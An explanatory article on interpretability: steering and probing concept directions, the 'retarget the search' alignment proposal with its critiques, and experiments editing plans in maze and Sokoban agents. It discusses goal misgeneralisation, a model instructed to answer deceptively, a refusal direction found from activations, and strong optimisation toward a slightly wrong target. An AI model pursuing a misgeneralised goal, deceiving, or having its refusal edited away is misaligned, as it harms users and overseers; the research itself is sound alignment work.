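# Using learned concepts as targets for a neural network's inference and planning

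## What it means to set a concept as a target inside a network

A neural network that has learned from text or games forms internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as "spider", "France", the past tense or "repeat the last choice". Researchers can detect many of these patterns and change them while the network runs by overwriting some of the numbers it is computing. A concept target is a pattern that someone sets in this way so that later computation works from it or toward it. If a network has inferred that the animal in a riddle is a spider, and an experimenter replaces "spider" with "ant", the network may then reason about ants, or the change may have no effect. If the experimenter sets a word as the end of a sentence, the network may or may not write a sentence that leads to it. Most work on these questions belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations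 inside trained networks, and much of it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to several thousand entries, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector at "it" can take on what "it" refers to. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there, often supplying remembered facts. Both add their output to the existing vector and leave the old content in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a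 layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer. The running total is called the residual stream, and it consists of a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the set of numbers at one layer and position for a given input. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

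Because each layer adds its output to a running total, anything an experimenter adds at a middle layer remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention can carry it to later positions but not to earlier ones. The network emits one token at a time, so any plan to end a line on a certain word must be present in the activations before that word appears.

### Concepts as directions

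A single number in an activation rarely stands for anything a person could name, because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions represent concepts better. A concept direction is a fixed vector v, and the strength of the concept in an activation h is the dot product h·v, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding the vector "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives a vector near "queen".

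Researchers disagree about how far this picture holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak claim that they represent some of them this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong claim. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and moving far enough along any one direction leaves the circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but each supporting case covers one concept in one model at particular layers. The choice of concept matters too. When researchers first looked inside a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, they could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The model represented the stones as "mine" and "yours" instead, and accuracy rose to 99 per cent when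 researchers looked for those concepts.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to average the network's activations over inputs where the concept is present and subtract the average over inputs where it is absent. For example, subtracting the average for requests a chatbot fulfils from the average for requests it refuses gives a direction for refusal. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. If the probe is linear, its weights are the direction.

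Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the z's. Each dictionary entry dᵢ is a feature, which people or other models label afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A transcoder similarly uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace how one concept gives rise to another. The dictionaries are not unique. Barez and colleagues note that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

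### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can read "past tense" off an activation with high accuracy even if the network doesn't use tense for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors.

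Larger models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task on which a probe picked out the correct answer in 74 per cent of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations in an object-counting vision model changed its count, although probes found little information about the count in those activations.

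In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how much each contributed to the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. When they built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, shared features flipped 12 per cent and probe-only features 8.5 per cent, so the size of the difference is less certain than which group had the larger effect. Finding a concept in the activations therefore doesn't establish that the network uses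 it. Testing that requires changing the concept and measuring whether the output changes.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the activation's component along v, giving h − (h·v)v/‖v‖². Patching replaces the activation with one from a second run of the network on a different input. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a narrower version, directional patching, which replaces only the component along v.

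If an activation is h = (2, 1, 3) and a concept's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the concept's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. On a second input, where the concept is prominent, the activation is (4, 7, 1) and the strength is 8.

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | Strength of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 5 | h + 5v | (5, 5, 3) | 7 |
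| Ablation | h − 2v | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
| Patching | copy the second run | (4, 7, 1) | 8 |
| Directional patching | h + (8 − 2)v | (5.6, 5.8, 3) | 8 |

Ordinary patching changed the third number from 3 to 1, even though that number has nothing to do with the concept. If the output then changes, the experimenter can't tell which difference caused it. Steering doesn't change the third number, but the experimenter has to choose α, and a large α can produce activations that never occur in normal use. With ablation, an unchanged output does not prove that the network wasn't using the concept, because the network may hold the same information in a second place or reach its answer by another path.

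An experimenter can also avoid the search for v by using a concept bottleneck and setting the concept's variable directly. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concept variables that a model's prediction must pass through.

### Premise, planned word and goal

A network can infer a concept and then use it as a premise for further reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer "spider", a word it never writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

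When an edit to a network's internal representation changes its answer, the model may be computing from the edited concept, or the edit may only be pushing it toward a particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that separates these explanations. The researchers trained models to write down a running state and update it by known rules, then edited the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. Suppose the text shows 4, the edit makes it 7, and the next step is to add 2. An answer of 9 fits both explanations. But if the next step is to subtract 2, a model computing from the edited state should answer 5, which a push toward 9 should not produce. The models' answers followed the edited state and changed correctly with the operation.

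When a model plans a word, the words before it must also fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows.

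A model can have the concept it needs for an answer and still fail to plan with it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Versions with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but their representation of that number was too weak to make them choose "is" over "are", so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

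A goal is what a plan serves, and it has no fixed word or place in the text. An agent that wants a refund for a customer might write an email, fill in a form or ring the bank, depending on which is possible. Steering the agent to write "refund" does not give it that goal. Hanna and Ameisen observe that a hidden goal can drive behaviour without producing any one word that reveals it, so a test of whether steering has set a goal has to cover the agent's actions as circumstances change.

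Changing a representation associated with an action may not produce that action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering agents along an action-associated direction produced the intended action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering along a random direction. The experiments covered only certain layers and directions, and the researchers had no direction known to work on that model for comparison, so a better choice might succeed. Still, the result shows that being able to change a rhyme or a leg count in a model's output is little evidence that the same method can change its actions.

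### Questions to ask of every case

To judge any experiment of this kind, readers need to know what the researchers set, what followed and how often, what else changed, and how the researchers knew what the representation meant.

"They steered toward France" doesn't specify which vector was used, at which layers and positions, or how strongly it was applied. The choice of layer alone can determine the outcome. In work on sentiment that Lee and colleagues review, steering was most effective in the middle layers and became less effective toward the final ones. A new output alone is weaker evidence of the effect than one that also has the right consequences, as in the test with the edited running state.

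Success rates need a baseline and should count only changes that reach the intended target. When the researchers skipped a whole attention or MLP block in the agents that resisted steering, the action changed in up to 29.2 per cent of cases. Those changes had no intended target, so the figure measures disruption and can't be read as an improvement on 3.6 per cent.

Side effects are hard to avoid completely. Networks probably represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing an activation along one also moves it slightly along others. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that their model still gave a valid "True" or "False" after each ablation, and that removing the shared features reduced the activation's size by only about 6 per cent.

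A representation may not mean what it seems to mean, and this is easy to miss. A feature that seems to stand for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. In Gemma, which had been instructed to answer deceptively, removing 16 of the shared truth features made the model more likely to answer "False" regardless of the facts. Among 800 statements, the edit changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" 4 times, and accuracy did not rise.

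## The proposal to aim an internal search at a learned concept

Alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that developers set an AI system's goal by editing it directly inside the system. Many proposals at the time for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, were elaborate training schemes that their designers said would work better with better interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that good enough tools would let developers skip the schemes. The idea became known by the post's subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search".

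It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the system has an internal concept that would serve as a target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the system, a process that can find plans for many different goals. Given both, developers would take three steps:

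1. Find the internal representation of the concept they want as the target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it plans toward that concept.

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it for solving customers' problems, and the problems it solves in training are mostly quick ones. The assistant might plan for short conversations, even if that means brushing customers off, although it has also learned what a solved problem looks like. Retargeting would leave its knowledge and planning ability unchanged but direct its planning toward "the problem is solved" instead of "the conversation is short".

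Alignment researchers call the assistant's fault a failure of inner alignment, in which the system pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal worth pursuing. Wentworth claimed that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, because developers write the goal into the system themselves, but leaves the outer problem unsolved. Wentworth considered this the main reason to think about the idea, since other schemes tended to move the hard part of alignment elsewhere, while this one removed part of it and made the rest easy to see.

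Wentworth expected complications even if both assumptions hold. Developers might have to build the target from several of the system's concepts, because no single one matches it. They would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep it from acquiring a bad goal while it was only partly formed. They would also need experiments to learn which targets they can express in a system's concepts. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be an easier target than "human values".

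### General-purpose search

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Many readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is far too slow for large problems. A person planning a trip to the shops meets Wentworth's definition without listing whole trips. They check their calendar first, because free time is scarce, and choose a shop later, because there are plenty.

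A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, shows how such a search can work. In a maze, it gives each point it could explore next a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the length of the path from the start to that point, and h estimates the distance from there to the exit. The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing where to search first. The algorithm always explores the point with the lowest f.

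The real distance to the exit is hard to know because walls force detours. But if we ignore the walls, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is easy to compute. This trick of dropping a constraint and using the answer to the easier problem as a guide to the harder one is called relaxation. In a small maze where two corridors lead from the start to junctions P and Q, the numbers might be these, in metres:

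| Point | Path so far (g) | Straight line to exit (h) | Score (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| R, reached through P | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Exit, reached through Q | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The algorithm explores P first. The only corridor beyond P bends away from the exit to R, where the score rises to 18, so the algorithm goes back to Q and reaches the exit after 13 metres. A straight line is never longer than the real route, so any path through R would be at least 18 metres long, and the algorithm can stop.

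We retarget this search by moving the exit. The algorithm then computes new straight-line distances, and nothing else in it has to change. A program that had memorised "right, then straight on" would have no comparable part to edit.

Wentworth's definition covers what a search does and leaves open how it works inside. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it would even include the matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which returns the best answer to many different problems without weighing any alternatives. *Searching for Search* (2022) made the related point that there are many more search algorithms than the usual examples suggest, and researchers don't know which to expect in a network. This matters for the second step of the proposal. Language-model agents now carry out a huge variety of tasks that users describe in a prompt, so they fit the behavioural definition fairly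 well, but that doesn't show where in the network the goal is represented, or whether it is represented in one place.

### Would training produce one?

Wentworth's case for the second assumption draws on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on why trained systems might come to contain optimisers of their own. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a system that faces many kinds of problem can save space by learning one method for finding plans instead of a separate routine for each. A general method also helps because it can call itself to solve subproblems. For example, planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle is easier after finding routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, and the same route-finder can do this if it accepts different destinations. A search that accepts many goals is therefore useful even to a system with only one final goal. Thane Ruthenis added that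 agents in the real world constantly meet situations for which they could not have memorised answers.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training doesn't select for internal search, commented on Wentworth's follow-up that the point about relaxation had substantially changed this view. Vendrov still had two doubts. The first was that recursion favours search only in networks that can loop, and a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. This doubt is weaker now that models write long chains of reasoning and use them as input for later steps. The second was that if training favoured small algorithms, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they were managing about 2. Much smaller models have since overtaken GPT-3, though better data and longer training explain a good deal of that.

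Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in the comments on Wentworth's original post. He gave a low initial probability to the claim that the system runs a retargetable search, because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it too weak to raise that probability much. He also argued that search takes a lot of computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans it generates.

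Suppose a company's planning system generates ten plans to raise profits and picks the best. If developers change the final test to "best for the staff", the system will pick whichever of the ten is least bad for the staff. The retargeting works in the sense that the system now applies the new test, but it still only generates plans for raising profits.

### Heuristics that fit only one goal

Shah also doubted that A* would be easy to retarget, since developers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and good heuristics are often specific to the goal. Wentworth replied that relaxation produces heuristics automatically, and that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with any destination in the maze, and picking a time first helps someone with a crowded calendar plan either a holiday or a dentist's appointment.

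Mark Xu's counterexample was Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised heuristics for judging whether a position is likely to win. Suppose someone retargets it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. (A player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, so a goal such as keeping them would work better as an example.) The search would still run, but the heuristics for winning would no longer speed it up, and the program's tables of solved endgames would be useless. Xu thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a whole new learning process. By the same reasoning, a system could have a good concept of human values and still be bad at working out which actions serve them.

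The two examples are compatible. All the destinations in a maze are goals of the same kind, and straight-line distance works for all of them, while winning a chess game and keeping pawns require judging the same board differently. How much efficiency a system loses when retargeted therefore depends on how far the new goal is from those it trained on. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems would be faster at most tasks, but answered that the dangerous systems will be the general ones. Another commenter thought a retargeted system's inefficiency would be acceptable if developers retargeted all its serious competitors too. Xu expected the efficiency gap to be too large for that, even under moderate competition.

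### Which goal to change

A system that uses search as a subroutine pursues many goals over time, and another part of the system chooses them. Shah asked whether the plan was to replace that part with a fixed concept. Shah also asked why, if this wouldn't severely impair the system, training hadn't already replaced that part with a fixed concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the outermost call, the search that pursues the system's overall goal, and let it set its own subgoals. In the driving example, they would change Seattle to Denver and let the route-finder keep choosing towns on the way. If they fixed every call on Denver, the route-finder could no longer look for a route to the next town. Shah agreed that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. He still expected real systems to depend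 more on habits tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether people could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, and pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. A person fixed on one goal would be very unlike a normal human, though, because most people act out of habit most of the time.

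The same argument resumed in the comments on *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), in which Wentworth still gave retargeting as the final step of the plan. A critic argued that a person's values have no single location but consist of drives, habits and principles spread across the whole mind, so an edit might get someone to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes but wouldn't make it their life's purpose. Another commenter replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the plans they come up with are not much worse than their usual ones. An edit that started this reasoning and kept it going would therefore already redirect a lot of planning ability. The critic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting toward well-defined research problems, if one accepts losing about nine-tenths of the person's full effort, but remained doubtful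 about human values.

### When the tools are only partly good enough

Retargeting requires a developer to identify the concept, the search and the connection between them. Shah preferred schemes that can work with partial knowledge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. If one of them can show only that its opponent's neurons for making pathogens are active, the judge has still learned something important, but this wouldn't tell a developer where to write a new goal. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this difference and on whether a search exists.

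Some proposals use interpretability to read a model's internals without editing them. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) suggested a detector that warns users whenever a language model is simulating a character with dangerous traits. Users could ignore the warning while the model writes a comic about a supervillain, but discard the text if the warning appears during work on a disarmament conference. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed reading the goal of a search and restarting training if the goal is wrong. That would take more computing than editing the goal but require less precise control.

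### Does the system have the right concept?

Wentworth's first assumption relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learning in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, remain useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a neural network would all have reason to track those quantities and ignore the rest.

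Human values are a big step from gases. Another critic of the 2025 update suggested that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, and may come less naturally to an AI. Wentworth reported progress on the mathematics of which information a good concept should contain, but much less on how a network represents that information, which someone would need to know to find the concept. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth had warned that researchers are guessing when they treat neurons or directions in activation space as the natural units of meaning. The units depend on the network and its environment, and researchers have to discover them.

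Even a concept the network has learned may be too vague. A network only needs to learn distinctions as fine as its training tasks require. If it has no concept of "human", developers might have to build one from "two-legged" and "without feathers", which also describes a plucked chicken. They could add "and not a chicken", but each exception makes the target longer, and there is no obvious place to stop.

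### Strong optimization toward a slightly wrong target

In the 2022 post, Wentworth wrote that aiming a superintelligence at not quite the right target would mean "game over". The 2023 version of *The Plan* explains which errors are dangerous. Let U(x) be the true value of a plan x and P(x) its value according to the system's concept, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x* is the plan that scores best on P, and y is the plan that is truly best, then

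U(x*) ≥ P(x*) − ε ≥ P(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

If each plan's estimated score is off by at most 1 point and the best possible plan is worth 100, the system picks a plan worth at least 98. A small error does little harm as long as it is small for every plan.

A concept that is a safe target for a weak search can be disastrous for a strong one if it is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong elsewhere. Wentworth's example is the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged the factory by the number of nails, it made huge numbers of useless tacks, and when they switched to weight, it made big useless lumps of metal. Similarly, a learned concept might score every ordinary plan within 1 point of its true value but give 150 points to one bizarre plan that is worth nothing. A weak search would probably never come across that plan, but a strong one would find it and choose it.

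Wentworth thinks some definitions can withstand this pressure. If engineers design a device so that its radio emissions have zero correlation with its internal signals, a clever eavesdropper may still recover the signals from more complicated statistical patterns. But no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signals from emissions that have zero mutual information with them. Nobody has a definition of human values or user intention that is nearly as robust.

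### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for Mediocre Alignment of Brain-Like Model-Based RL AGI*, developed a version for model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and builds a model of the world. The agent uses this model to consider plans, and a separate value function scores how appealing each thought or plan is. Developers would find the pattern for "human flourishing" in the world model and set its value very high. The agent should then favour plans that involve human flourishing, much as a person who came to find the moon very appealing would organise their life around it. This version doesn't rely on training happening to produce a search, because the programmers build the planner and the value function themselves.

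Byrnes thought such an agent would not convince itself that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge that option by its current values. For example, someone who loves the moon and learns that a villain plans to blow it up doesn't solve the problem by deciding that "the moon" means a paper circle on the ceiling. A reader remarked that people fool themselves like this all the time. It is also hard to tell whether a pattern stands for human flourishing itself or for a person saying the words "human flourishing".

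Byrnes's plan also has to keep working as the agent learns. Developers set the value at one moment, but the agent later meets new situations, forms new concepts and thinks of options that nobody had considered. It may have to decide whether an entirely new way of living counts as flourishing, and the old pattern may not settle the question. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes wrote that the plan has "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all", and named its conflict with continuous learning among the main concerns.

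## Changing the goals and plans of game-playing agents

An early test of retargeting used an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that takes an image of the maze and outputs a probability for each move. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes walked to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner anyway, a fault called goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network that tracks the cheese, then tried to steer the agent by editing that part.

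The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted which way it would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An efficient route-finder would use only the number of steps, so the agent's pursuit of cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

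A convolutional network arranges its activations in grids, or channels, that each cover the whole picture. About halfway through this network are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, 32,768 in all. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels that were active at its position. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, so the channels mostly encode the cheese's position but also something else.

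### Moving the target with one number

The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 at a position of their choice. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ of the correct move at each of the t steps to the chosen square and computed

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

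P is the geometric mean of the step probabilities along a path, so the chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move is much lower. If the probabilities on a three-step path are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, P is 0.6, but the chance of completing the path is 0.216. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 cheese-tracking channels. With a constant probability of 0.647 per step, the chance of completing a ten-step path would be a little over 1 per cent. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

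The edits succeeded less often when the chosen square was further from the path between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner. The unedited agent rarely went to such squares either. The edits made the agent more likely to reach the chosen square at every distance, but they couldn't make it go to every chosen square.

They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In most of the mazes they inspected, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, so it is better to think of the vector as representing cheese at a particular location than as representing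 a desire for cheese.

The edit to channel 55 likewise changed where the maze agent went without changing its goal, much as someone who hears that a shop has moved will go to the new address for the same groceries. The agent went to a new place because the network treated that place as the location of the cheese. This resembles moving the exit in a route-finding algorithm, and the rest of the network did steer the agent around the walls to the new location. But the study didn't identify any process that compares routes, and the pull of nearby cheese and the failures in distant corners are what one would expect from a learned reflex. The experiment shows that people can move an agent's target, but it is weak evidence that the agent searches for a route.

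In the same year, Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project, and several of its other authors steered language models using differences between activations. Researchers studying game-playing agents turned to what a network computes once it has a target.

### How a Sokoban agent plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays levels with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The agent uses a 2019 design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Each layer has a memory that holds 32 numbers for each square of the board and carries over from one tick to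 the next. The agent learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game or a search procedure.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes that read the 32 numbers at a single square recovered both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself. Letting the probes also read neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent represents its plan for a square at the matching position in its memory.

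When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The agent also revised routes that had problems. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. A few ticks later, it had switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old plan.

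The agent made better plans when it had more time. In one experiment, it had to stand still for up to five steps before its first move, in levels where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target would seal off a corridor with another box at the end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time, but it needed three extra steps to do the same when the corridor was 14 squares long. An agent that plans backward from the far end would need more time for a longer corridor, while one acting on a fixed reflex would not obviously need it.

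Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. They found channels that each stand for one direction. A high value at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. The network's weights copy these values from square to square, which extends the route. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route to erase a dead end. If two directions are active at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one prevails.

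The researchers tested this account by making the negative values at the walls positive. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit stopped the agent from erasing part of a route in 85 per cent of the cases tested for distant-move channels and 49 per cent of those for imminent-move channels. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more agents they trained separately.

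By 2026, such findings had become a standard to test against. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for emergent planning in reinforcement-learning agents, including representations that predict several steps ahead, and plans that improve from tick to tick and grow forward from boxes and backward from targets.

### Rewriting the plan

To show that the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. To change the plan at a square, they added the probe's vector for the answer they wanted to the agent's memory at that square. They used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, each with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" at the squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if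 the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control tests for the agent's own route, random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied enormously. This is probably because there were only two routes, so any edit that disrupted the agent's plan to take the short one could send it down the long one. The box edits in layer 3 are stronger evidence, since random vectors almost never worked there.

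Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 corridor levels, the agent failed every level unless it had extra time. When Bush and colleagues wrote into its memory that it would step into the corridor, or that it would push aside the box at the entrance, it solved levels it had otherwise failed. Success depended heavily on which layer was edited. In layer 2, the edit about the agent's step was highly successful, while the edit about the box did no better than random vectors.

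Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test at about the same time. They used difficult levels from a standard collection, and edited single steps of the plan instead of whole routes. Their edit also controlled the strength more carefully. For an activation h and a probe direction p, they computed

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

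This raises the probe's score h·p to α if it is below α and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For box directions, α is 30, so a score of 4 for "up" would rise to 30. The scores for the other directions and for "never" are set to zero.

The edits changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have got the box stuck, and the agent avoided it despite the edit. The researchers therefore also reported a best-case success rate, which counts a success if the agent accepts any of the three alternative directions. In 2025 they ran a similar test by editing the direction channels directly, without probes.

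| What the edit set | Probe, average | Probe, best case | Channels (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Which box to move next | 5.5% | 15.1% | not tested |
| Which target to fill next | 4.6% | 13.2% | not tested |

The agent's own direction was much harder to change here than in Bush and colleagues' levels, where the researchers edited several squares and repeated the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the channels for the agent's movement only matter when it isn't pushing a box, and they didn't exclude moves where it was pushing one.

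Editing the channels that hold only the agent's next action had the highest success rate, at 98.9 to 99.7 per cent. But these channels sit just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly. The lower score for box directions is better evidence about planning, because those channels represent moves that may be dozens of steps away.

### A new route or a new goal?

The evidence for internal search is much stronger in the Sokoban agent than in the maze agent. The Sokoban agent builds several partial routes, drops the ones that fail and makes better plans when given more time. It can plan even in levels where its character is missing from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

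A year earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues had reported with low confidence that the agent did not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the levels that took A* the most computation weren't the ones where the agent needed the most extra time. The later study found that plans compete, but through the strength of their activations instead of a separate score. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition, but the agent certainly does more than react reflexively.

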